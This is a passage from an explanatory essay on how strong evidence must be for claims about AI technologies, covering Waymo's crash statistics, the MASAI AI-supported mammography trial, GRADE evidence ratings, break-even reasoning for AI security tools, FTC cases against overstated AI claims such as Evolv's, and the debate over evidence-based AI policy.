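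The comparison still doesn't account for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the data on human mileage are annual averages. The human drivers in the comparison also include drunk and distracted ones. Including them is reasonable for estimating how Waymo changes road safety today, but the result doesn't show that its cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. A city replacing taxis might prefer a comparison with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) includes a comparison with human ride-hailing in San Francisco, but Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles in its pilot there at the time.

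The Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist sets out good practice for such studies. Its lead author, Scanlon, also led the paper behind Waymo's human benchmarks. Under the checklist, researchers should align the automated-vehicle and benchmark data as closely as the available records allow, reconcile differences in reporting, and give results as crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. The same gain in miles per crash can reflect different reductions in crashes. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

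### How road mix alone creates a benefit

Manufacturers of driver-assistance systems often use much looser comparisons. For years Tesla has compared miles per crash with Autopilot on to the average for all American driving. But drivers use such systems mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

Suppose drivers have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2.5 on other roads, and an assistance system makes no difference on either.

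| | Share of miles on motorways | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| With the system on | 90% | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.70 |
| All driving | 30% | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.90 |

The manufacturer can report 63% fewer crashes, or 2.7 times as many miles between them. Even if the system raised the risk by half on every road, the crash rate with it on would be 1.05, still 45% below the average. Weighting the human rates by the system's own mix of roads would give a benchmark of 0.70, which equals the system's actual rate and would show that the system has no effect.

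Crash counts are also weak evidence of safety when they don't account for miles driven. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites more than 2,400 reported crashes of American vehicles with driver assistance between July 2021 and November 2023, compared with nearly 340 for fully automated vehicles. Most of the driver-assistance crashes involved Teslas, which may only reflect how many Teslas are on the road.

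Waymo's record can't show whether driver assistance improves safety either. These systems need a person to stay alert and take over, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that supervising them is monotonous and that many drivers trust them too much. A fair study would also need a rule for who counts as the driver when a person takes over just before a crash. The federal reporting rule counts a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

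### Independent checks on Waymo

Waymo's researchers developed the methods behind its figures, and the company gains from a good result. But it has limited its discretion by using crash reports that the law requires and publishing the data for anyone to reanalyse. Mileage is the main figure that outsiders must take on trust, and Waymo would have to overstate it more than fivefold for that error alone to produce the 82% reduction.

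The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by car insurers, has done its own analysis. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 977 incidents involving automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and removed those that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads or happened under manual control. They judged that 22% of the remaining 736 were definitely or possibly serious enough that a reasonable person would have called the police if the vehicle had been an ordinary car.

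Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same urban areas. Allowing for chance in those 64 crashes, the reduction could be from about 59% to 75%. Teoh and colleagues judged subjectively which crashes were reportable, but the two rates would be equal only if they had missed about twice as many reportable crashes as they found.

IIHS found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though based on few crashes. The San Francisco figure is not directly comparable with Waymo's 90% reduction, which covers injuries rather than all such crashes. IIHS also compared Waymo with the whole urban area, without adjusting for the taxis being more likely to drive in its denser parts. For injury crashes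 across all cities, IIHS estimated an 81% reduction, which is close to Waymo's estimate.

Crashes in which a car is hit from behind offer a partial negative control, because they depend largely on the other driver. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they ran into the back of human-driven cars, while Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. We would expect this difference if the software were responsible for the reductions. Smoother braking could explain the 40%. Even if all of it came from a benchmark that overstated how often human drivers crash, correcting every crash type by the same amount would leave Waymo with about 47% fewer crashes.

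Jang compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and can include every operator. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. These results agree with Waymo's in direction, but shares of crashes can't show whether driverless cars crash less overall.

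Jang also found that about half of the driverless cars in crashes were empty, so they had no occupants who could be hurt. Among crashes that met a severity threshold, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles caused an injury, compared with 44% when the driverless vehicle had passengers and 66% for human drivers. Empty vehicles therefore account for about 42% of the gap between driverless vehicles and human drivers. If all of Waymo's crashes caused injuries as often as those of occupied driverless vehicles, its 82% reduction would fall to roughly 72%. This estimate is rough because Jang's sample covers other companies and trips with passengers may use different roads. Waymo points out that airbags also deploy in empty cars, and its airbag figures show a similar reduction.

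Even independent studies rely on what operators write. Jang used an AI model to determine from the operators' accounts which vehicle had struck the other, and compared its answers with structured data on where the vehicles made contact. Those data showed the automated vehicle hitting the other one in 26 crashes, of which the model identified only 7. Jang therefore used the contact data instead.

### Why deaths are harder to judge

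Americans have had roughly 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*. At that rate, human drivers would have had three or four over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even no fatal crashes over that distance would be only modest evidence that Waymo is safer, since a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none up to 5% of the time. Showing that a company's cars have half the human rate of fatal crashes would take about two billion miles.

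The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads where Waymo's data include few or no miles. Waymo counts deaths in its serious-injury category and doesn't report them separately. That category contains only about three Waymo crashes, too few to analyse deaths separately.

A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but it is still a surrogate for deaths. Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A simulation can test situations that are too rare to wait for, but its result depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

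### The MASAI trial

Swedish women normally have a mammogram every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists read each one. In the MASAI trial, software called Transpara scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, with the software helping them find suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, without AI.

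*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of a registered trial funded by public bodies and Swedish cancer organisations. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and excluded only 19 from the analysis.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
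|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the detection rates. The panel adds that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% without a significant rise in false positives. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an earlier safety analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p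 = 0.052).

### Why interval cancers matter more than detection

Interval cancers are cancers that appear between screenings. Radiologists missed some of them on the last mammogram, and others grew afterwards. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and women who have them are more likely to die.

Finding more cancers at screening does not always benefit patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and a woman who learns of one may have unnecessary surgery. Others would have been just as treatable at the next screening. A fall in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, is better evidence that screening has found dangerous tumours earlier.

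The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, followed by 82 and 93 interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The remaining 65 may include tumours that the next screening would have found and tumours that would never have caused harm, and some of the difference may be due to chance. The panel considers finding the extra cancers a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many would have become dangerous.

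Sensitivity can mislead in the same way. If AI had found 76 extra harmless tumours and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%.

Even perfect reading could not prevent every interval cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw no sign of cancer in 69% of cases, even in hindsight. If the same was true in Sweden, radiologists could have seen signs of only about 29 of the control group's 93 interval cancers, so a reduction of 11 would be quite large. Software may, however, detect signs that people can't.

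Interval cancers are still a surrogate for deaths, which the trial has not reported.

### What non-inferiority means

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by less than a margin set in advance, if it is worse at all. The margin was 20%, so the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates had to lie below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI passed.

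This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, here 44% less reading. The margin sets how much harm is acceptable in return. In this trial, the 20% margin corresponds to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. A health service might reasonably want a stricter limit, and AI would have failed with a margin of 15%.

The trial passed narrowly. By the standard approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper limit to about 1.21. There were so few interval cancers in total that the AI group's rate had to be about 11% lower than the control group's for the trial to rule out a 20% increase. If AI had made no difference, the trial would have had about a one-in-five chance of passing.

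Passing doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval for the ratio includes 1 and the p-value is 0.41. Femtech Insider nevertheless relayed a claim by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, that the software contributed to a 12% reduction in interval cancers and to 27% fewer aggressive cancers. The 27% comes from comparing 43 cancers with 59, a difference that Gommers and colleagues report only descriptively. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) also attributes the 12% reduction to AI. A more accurate claim would be that AI greatly reduced radiologists' work, found more cancers, and probably did not increase interval cancers by more than a fifth.

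The same design would suit AI tools that save analysts' time. The results of Microsoft's phishing trial were compatible with a 16-point fall in detection, so the agent would have failed any test that allowed only a smaller fall.

### Which of these conditions cybersecurity has

Breaches are common enough to study in a trial like MASAI. Fewer than 2 women in 1,000 in that trial developed an interval cancer, whereas several firms in 100 may have a breach each year. MASAI could study such a rare outcome because the women were already coming for mammograms, so each extra participant cost little. Only insurers and managed service providers have similar access to large numbers of firms.

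The law also helped, because American operators have to report crashes of automated vehicles, and Sweden has required doctors to report cancers to a national register since 1958. A researcher can therefore learn what happened to a participant without relying on the participant or the seller. In security, reporting duties are partial and no register covers most firms. Breaches are also harder to observe, because a firm without a good detector may never notice one, whereas a deployed airbag or a growing tumour eventually becomes obvious.

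To calculate a rate, researchers also need to know how much people used the technology. Even in driving, companies don't have to publish their mileage, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Security vendors' logs would provide usage data for their products, but nobody requires vendors to share them with researchers who know which firms had breaches.

City driving and mammograms change little from year to year, but the software is updated. Waymo pools the results of many versions, and MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that, on old mammograms from Norway, version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. The share of interval cancers given that score hardly changed, at 44.5% and 45.0%. Such a test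 can't replace a new trial, but it gives some reason to think that the old result still applies. A security vendor can replay last year's alerts through a new model just as easily, but the result will be less informative because attackers will have changed their methods since then.

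## How much evidence a decision needs

No AI security tool has evidence as good as Waymo's crash record or the MASAI trial, yet firms have to decide now whether to buy one. A firm can sensibly act on weak evidence if the tool is cheap and easy to cancel. A government that wants to force every hospital to install the same tool needs much stronger evidence. It helps to rate the evidence first and then ask what rating the decision requires.

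### How GRADE rates evidence

GRADE, which medicine developed after its simpler rankings, has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. A high rating means that raters are very confident the true effect is close to the estimate. Randomized trials start at high. Observational studies start at low because, as *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains, users and non-users of a treatment may still differ after any statistical adjustment. Five problems can then lower the rating.

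| Problem | Meaning | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in a study's design or conduct could distort its result | IBM did not adjust for how well firms manage security |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree and nobody can explain why | Estimates for AI coding tools range from no clear effect to over 60% more output |
| Indirectness | The studies cover different people, tools or outcomes from the ones in question | A buyer wants fewer breaches, but the study measured time to close an alert |
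| Imprecision | The confidence interval includes results that would lead to different decisions | Microsoft's 30% faster resolution could be anything from under 1% to 51% |
| Publication bias | Unfavourable studies probably exist but nobody has published them | A vendor publishes one pilot and may have run ten |

A bias that works against the result is not a reason to lower the rating. Guyatt and colleagues describe trials in which doctors knew which malaria patients were taking an extra drug, primaquine. Doctors who know this tend to blame more symptoms on the drug, but the trials still recorded no increase in side effects, so the bias strengthens the conclusion. Similarly, if firms with an AI detector search harder for breaches and still find fewer, the extra searching can't explain the difference.

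A large effect can raise the rating of an observational study that has no other serious faults. Raters consider raising it one level for a relative risk below 0.5 or above 2, and two levels for one below 0.2 or above 5, because hidden differences between groups rarely produce relative risks that extreme. But in the earlier example of a driver-assistance system that did nothing, the mix of roads alone produced a relative risk of 0.37, which is below the 0.5 threshold.

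The rating can also go up if a larger dose produces a larger effect, but that pattern can mislead too. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer. Smoking was the real cause, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. IBM's figures improve with greater use of AI, which could mislead in the same way.

For some harms, a study needs no comparison group. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found that the procedure caused bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. Guyatt and colleagues consider this as reliable as a good trial, because these events rarely happen in a given month to people who haven't had the procedure. A count of how often an AI agent wrongly locks employees out of their accounts would be convincing for the same reason.

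### Four claims about AI

The table applies these rules to four results from earlier sections.

| Claim | Starting level | Changes | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lowers the cost of a breach (IBM) | Low | Down for risk of bias | Very low |
| Security Copilot speeds up incident resolution (Microsoft) | Low | Down for risk of bias and imprecision | Very low |
| An AI agent helps analysts find more phishing emails per minute (Microsoft) | High | Down for indirectness and suspected publication bias | Low |
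| Waymo's cars have fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers | Low | Up one level for a large effect | Moderate |

The phishing result loses a level because the headline figures are calculated for a shortened queue that no analyst in the trial worked with. It loses another for suspected publication bias, because the only evidence is one trial by the company that sells the agent. CLARITY Research's *Core GRADE*, a page where the method's developers answer questions, says raters may suspect this bias when only one study exists. A rater who doesn't suspect it here would rate the claim moderate.

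Waymo's relative risk of 0.18 is low enough to raise the rating two levels, but its confidence interval reaches 0.21. Guyatt and colleagues want the whole interval to fall below the threshold, so raising the rating one level is safer. The insurers' estimate for police-reportable crashes, a relative risk of 0.32, also supports a rise of only one level. Even with that smaller rise, this observational comparison ranks above a randomized trial, which could not happen in medicine's older rankings.

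All four ratings would be lower for broader claims. For example, the phishing trial provides very little evidence about breaches. A very low rating means that the true effect could easily be very different from the estimate, not that the tool is useless.

### The break-even calculation

Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, treat the move from evidence to a decision as a separate step. For a firm thinking of buying a tool, that step can start with a simple division. If the tool costs $C$ a year and the firm expects to lose $L$ a year to breaches, the tool pays for itself when it reduces those losses by at least

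$$r = \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose an AI security tool costs $200,000 a year. A firm with a 5% yearly chance of a $5 million breach expects to lose $250,000 a year, so the tool must cut that risk by 80% to break even. A firm with a 20% yearly chance of a $20 million breach expects to lose $4 million a year, so a 5% cut is enough.

The two firms should therefore draw different conclusions from the same study. The $1.93 million saving IBM reports is about 33% of what a breach costs firms without AI. Even if AI caused all of that saving, the tool would save the first firm about $81,000 a year, less than half the tool's price, so further research into how much of the saving AI caused could not justify the purchase. The second firm would save $1.3 million, and would still break even if bias accounted for 85% of the difference IBM found.

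The second firm can expect to break even on a tool that probably does nothing. If there is a 25% chance that the tool cuts breach risk by 20% and a 75% chance that it has no effect, the expected cut is 5%, which is the firm's break-even point. If the firm could first find out whether the tool worked, it would buy the tool only if it did, and would then gain $600,000 a year after paying for it. A 25% chance of that gain is worth $150,000 a year. For 1,000 such firms, that knowledge would be worth $150 million a year, so an insurer, a trade association or a government has much more reason to pay for a trial than any single buyer does.

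Other costs and benefits change the threshold. If the tool also saves the first firm $150,000 of analysts' time, it needs to cut losses by only 20%. If the second firm could cut its losses by 10% by spending the same $200,000 on installing security updates faster, the AI tool has to cut them by more than 10%, rather than 5%. The calculation assumes that the tool does no harm.

### Five decisions with different standards

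The right standard depends on what a mistake would cost, how easily someone could undo it, and what is lost by waiting.

| Decision | Cost of a mistake | How easy it is to undo | Cost of waiting | Reasonable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Some staff time and a small fee | Easy | The firm learns later | A plausible mechanism and a test on the firm's own data |
| Full rollout | A long contract, and perhaps lost staff | Hard once the firm depends on the tool | Possible breaches in the meantime | A randomized comparison, with a likely benefit above break-even |
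| Insurance discount | Lost premiums | Easy at the next renewal | Customers may go to a rival | Claims records showing that users claim less |
| Legal mandate | Every firm pays | Slow | Possible breaches at many firms | Consistent evidence on breaches or losses, including at firms that would not choose the tool |
| Advertisement | Many buyers choose badly | The seller can withdraw it, but contracts remain | Lost sales | Evidence that matches the claim, before anyone sees it |

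The insurer is unusual because it doesn't need to know whether the tool works. In the earlier example of a useless tool that well-run firms preferred, 3.2% of adopters had a breach, compared with 5.2% of non-adopters. An insurer could give adopters a discount and still make money, since adoption is a sign of good management. But if every firm installed the tool to get the discount, adopters' risk would rise to 4.4%, the average for all firms, and lower claims would no longer offset the discount.

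A mandate also needs causal evidence, because it forces badly run firms to buy what well-run firms chose. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* concludes that laws requiring specific security measures are unlikely to reduce risk, because the measures' effect depends heavily on how a firm implements them. It recommends instead policies that make security work easier, such as public funding for the National Vulnerability Database, an American catalogue of software flaws.

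The effect of delay and reversibility can be calculated too. Suppose a government could require 10,000 firms to install a tool that costs each of them $20,000 a year, or $200 million in total. If the tool works, it prevents 100 breaches a year at $5 million each, for a net gain of $300 million. A one-year trial would settle whether it works. If the government can repeal the mandate as soon as the trial ends, acting now is better when the probability $p$ that the tool works satisfies

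$$300p > 200(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 40\%$$

If repeal takes until the end of the fifth year, a mistake costs $1 billion instead of $200 million, and the government should be at least 77% sure before it acts. A law that expires after a year unless the evidence supports renewing it can therefore reasonably rest on weaker evidence than a permanent law.

### What advertisers must be able to prove

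In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the standard for advertisements. The FTC (1984) explained in a policy statement that advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before they publish it. What counts as reasonable depends on six factors:

- the type of claim;
- the product;
- the consequences if the claim is false;
- the benefits if it is true;
- the cost of obtaining evidence;
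- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable.

An advertisement that refers to evidence, with words such as "tests prove" or "studies show", has to meet a stricter test. The company must have at least the evidence that the advertisement states or implies it has. By this standard, a vendor that says studies show its tool prevents breaches would need studies of breaches, not just figures for time to resolve.

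A company must also have its evidence before it makes the claim. If it advertises a result in March and runs the study in June, it has broken the rule, even if the study supports the claim. The FTC may then decide not to sue, since it also considers whether the claim is true, but it won't let a company make up for inadequate evidence by gathering entirely new evidence later.

Business customers have the same protection as consumers. In a law firm's review, *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, Fleischaker (2026) counts more than a dozen FTC cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI abilities and reports that many recent cases involve claims made to businesses. The advertising industry's own review body has criticised productivity claims that rest on users' impressions instead of measurements.

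The rule doesn't require a randomized trial for every claim. The FTC's case against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text, was about accuracy. The FTC alleged that Workado advertised 98% accuracy when independent testing on general text found 53%, which is little better than guessing at random if half the texts are human. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a note to the law firm's clients, says the standard of proof for AI performance is still developing and will probably involve how a company trained and tested its model.

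### The Evolv case

The FTC brought a case against Evolv, which makes Express, a walk-through scanner that uses AI to distinguish weapons from harmless objects. More than 800 American schools had the scanner. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that Express would detect all weapons and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student with it. The school then made the scanner more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of the people who walk through set off a false alarm, a school with 1,000 students would make about 500 unnecessary searches every morning and would be unlikely to save 70% on labour.

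The complaint also concerned Evolv's evidence. Evolv had advertised a test by a "fully independent third party", the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the FTC's allegation that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove unfavourable findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reports that Evolv released a 25-page version in which Express did fairly well. A 52-page version, which became public by mistake, showed that Express had detected only 58% of knives.

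Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid no money. In a statement in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company said that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. The settlement concerns what Evolv said about its Express scanner, not whether schools may use it. But the complaint alleges that the scanner missed weapons, so the settlement is not an endorsement.

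The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results without "competent and reliable evidence". Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

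Schools that had tried the scanner for at least 30 days before buying it were not given this right. Excluding them makes sense for false alarms, which a school notices on the first morning, but less sense for missed weapons. Few students bring a knife to school, and staff may never learn that the scanner missed one unless somebody uses it. A pilot of an AI tool for detecting network intrusions has the same limitation.

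### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments face a harder version of this problem when they decide whether to regulate AI itself. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and wrote that the state's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

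Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that such demands can delay rules until long after society needs them. They compare recent arguments about AI with a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony that Congress should not act on tobacco without a thorough understanding. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

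The existing evidence on AI may be misleading for several reasons. Companies choose what to disclose, and many researchers work for them or take their money. Some harms are hard to measure, and others have never happened before. A short record without a disaster doesn't show that the risk is low. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it was destroyed in 1986. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, nine successes are compatible with a risk of disaster of up to 28% per flight.

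Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to document their work. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutritional information is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because the rules would produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and paying for independent risk assessments.

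Bommasani and his co-authors also want policy to generate evidence. They call for testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. They also propose that governments agree in advance what they will do if particular evidence appears, so that people who disagree about when it will appear can still work together on a response. They too mention tobacco and fossil fuels as cases where companies used uncertainty to prevent action. The two groups therefore agree on much of what to do next. They disagree more about whether it is wise to ask for a high standard of evidence when companies can make the same demand to block any rule.

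Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. That is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

The history of tobacco supports their argument only in part. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, and male smokers had roughly ten times the risk of non-smokers. Under GRADE's rules, an effect that large could raise the rating of observational evidence by two levels. The tobacco industry was denying strong evidence, whereas some of the feared harms from AI have not happened yet. The tobacco case is a good warning about companies that keep raising the standard of proof, but it doesn't show how to act when evidence is scarce.

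Claims about the cost of process regulation also need evidence. Casper and colleagues consider the downside of registering a model practically negligible, which is plausible since registering means filling in a form. Independent risk assessments cost more, but Casper and colleagues argue that a law would add little to the leading developers' burden because they have already promised to do much of this work.

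### Should warnings meet the same standard as claims of benefit?

One view is that warnings of harm should meet the same standard of evidence as claims of benefit. People who warn of harm can be as biased as people who promise benefits, and a company that sells protection gains from both. The withdrawn paper that attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI would have failed any reasonable standard. Unjustified caution can also do harm. If Waymo's figures are right, a city that bans its cars because of a weak warning will have more injuries than if it had allowed them. Anyone who proposes a safety rule is also claiming a benefit, that the rule will reduce harm.

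Another view is that warnings deserve a lower standard of evidence, because ignoring a true warning can be far worse than heeding a false one. A $1 million precaution that would prevent a $1 billion disaster is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is more than 1 in 1,000. The company that makes a product also usually has the best data on its risks, so requiring strong evidence for warnings rewards the company for not investigating those risks. The FTC already treats the harm from a false claim as one of six factors in deciding how much evidence an advertiser needs.

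The weakness of the second answer is that someone has to estimate the chance of disaster. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimates of the risk from highly advanced AI are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. If they are right, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 is hard to apply, and almost any frightening scenario could meet it. But a government that does nothing is also betting that the chance is too low to justify the precaution.

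Much of the disagreement disappears if people rate the evidence separately from deciding how strong it must be to justify a decision. A biased study deserves a low rating whether it finds a benefit or a harm. A government can then reasonably accept low-certainty evidence as grounds for requiring incident reports, and still demand much stronger evidence before it bans a product or makes one compulsory.

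### Three objections to requiring trials

In 2003 Gordon Smith and Jill Pell published a joke review in the *BMJ* reporting that they could find no randomized trials of parachutes. They suggested that anyone who accepts only randomized evidence should volunteer for a parachute trial. People who oppose trials still use the argument. Guyatt and colleagues accept the serious point behind it in their GRADE guidance, where they list treatments whose benefits are so obvious that nobody has thought a formal comparison worthwhile, such as adrenaline for anaphylactic shock and dialysis for terminal kidney failure.

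These patients almost always did badly without treatment and much better with it. Security is different, because most firms get through a year without a breach whether or not they have the tool. If the risk is 5% and a tool cuts it by a fifth, 96 firms in 100 avoid a breach instead of 95, and no security chief could notice that difference from experience. Some AI results are obvious enough to need no trial. If a model finds a software flaw and an engineer can reproduce it, the flaw exists, but it is much less obvious whether finding it prevented an attack.

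A more practical objection is that vendors replace their models faster than researchers can finish a trial. This is a problem for trials that count breaches over several years, but less so for the phishing trial, in which each analyst sorted only 25 emails. Observational studies also go out of date. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* excluded studies from before 2017, partly because the rise of ransomware had changed the threats that firms face.

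The objection also creates a problem for sellers, who can't reasonably argue that a tool is too new to test and also advertise how well it works. If a model changes so quickly that last year's trial no longer applies, last year's customer survey doesn't apply either. Fleischaker advises companies that present-tense claims need evidence about the current product.

Finally, some people argue that a known mechanism is enough evidence. This is a good argument when there are few steps between the tool and the harm, as with closing an unused entrance to a network. An AI assistant that summarises alerts depends on more steps. The summary must be right, the analyst must read it, believe it and act in time, and the attacker must have no other way in. If each of these five conditions has an independent 80% chance of being met, all five are met only about a third of the time.

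A study of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic security measures, illustrates the difficulty. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* recounts that the researchers imagined four firms and drew 200 software flaws at random from a list of 10,000. Of these, 137 could have affected the firms, and the scheme's measures fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those. But the study assumed that firms installed updates promptly, which many don't, and real attackers choose flaws that suit them rather than picking at random.

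Evidence from real attacks is more modest. A study of Google accounts found that asking users to confirm a login on their own device stopped 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. The mechanism was the same, but determined attackers were better at getting around it. A good mechanism is therefore a strong reason to try a tool, and often a sufficient one if the tool is cheap, but a buyer can't tell from the mechanism whether the benefit will be above 5% or above 80%.
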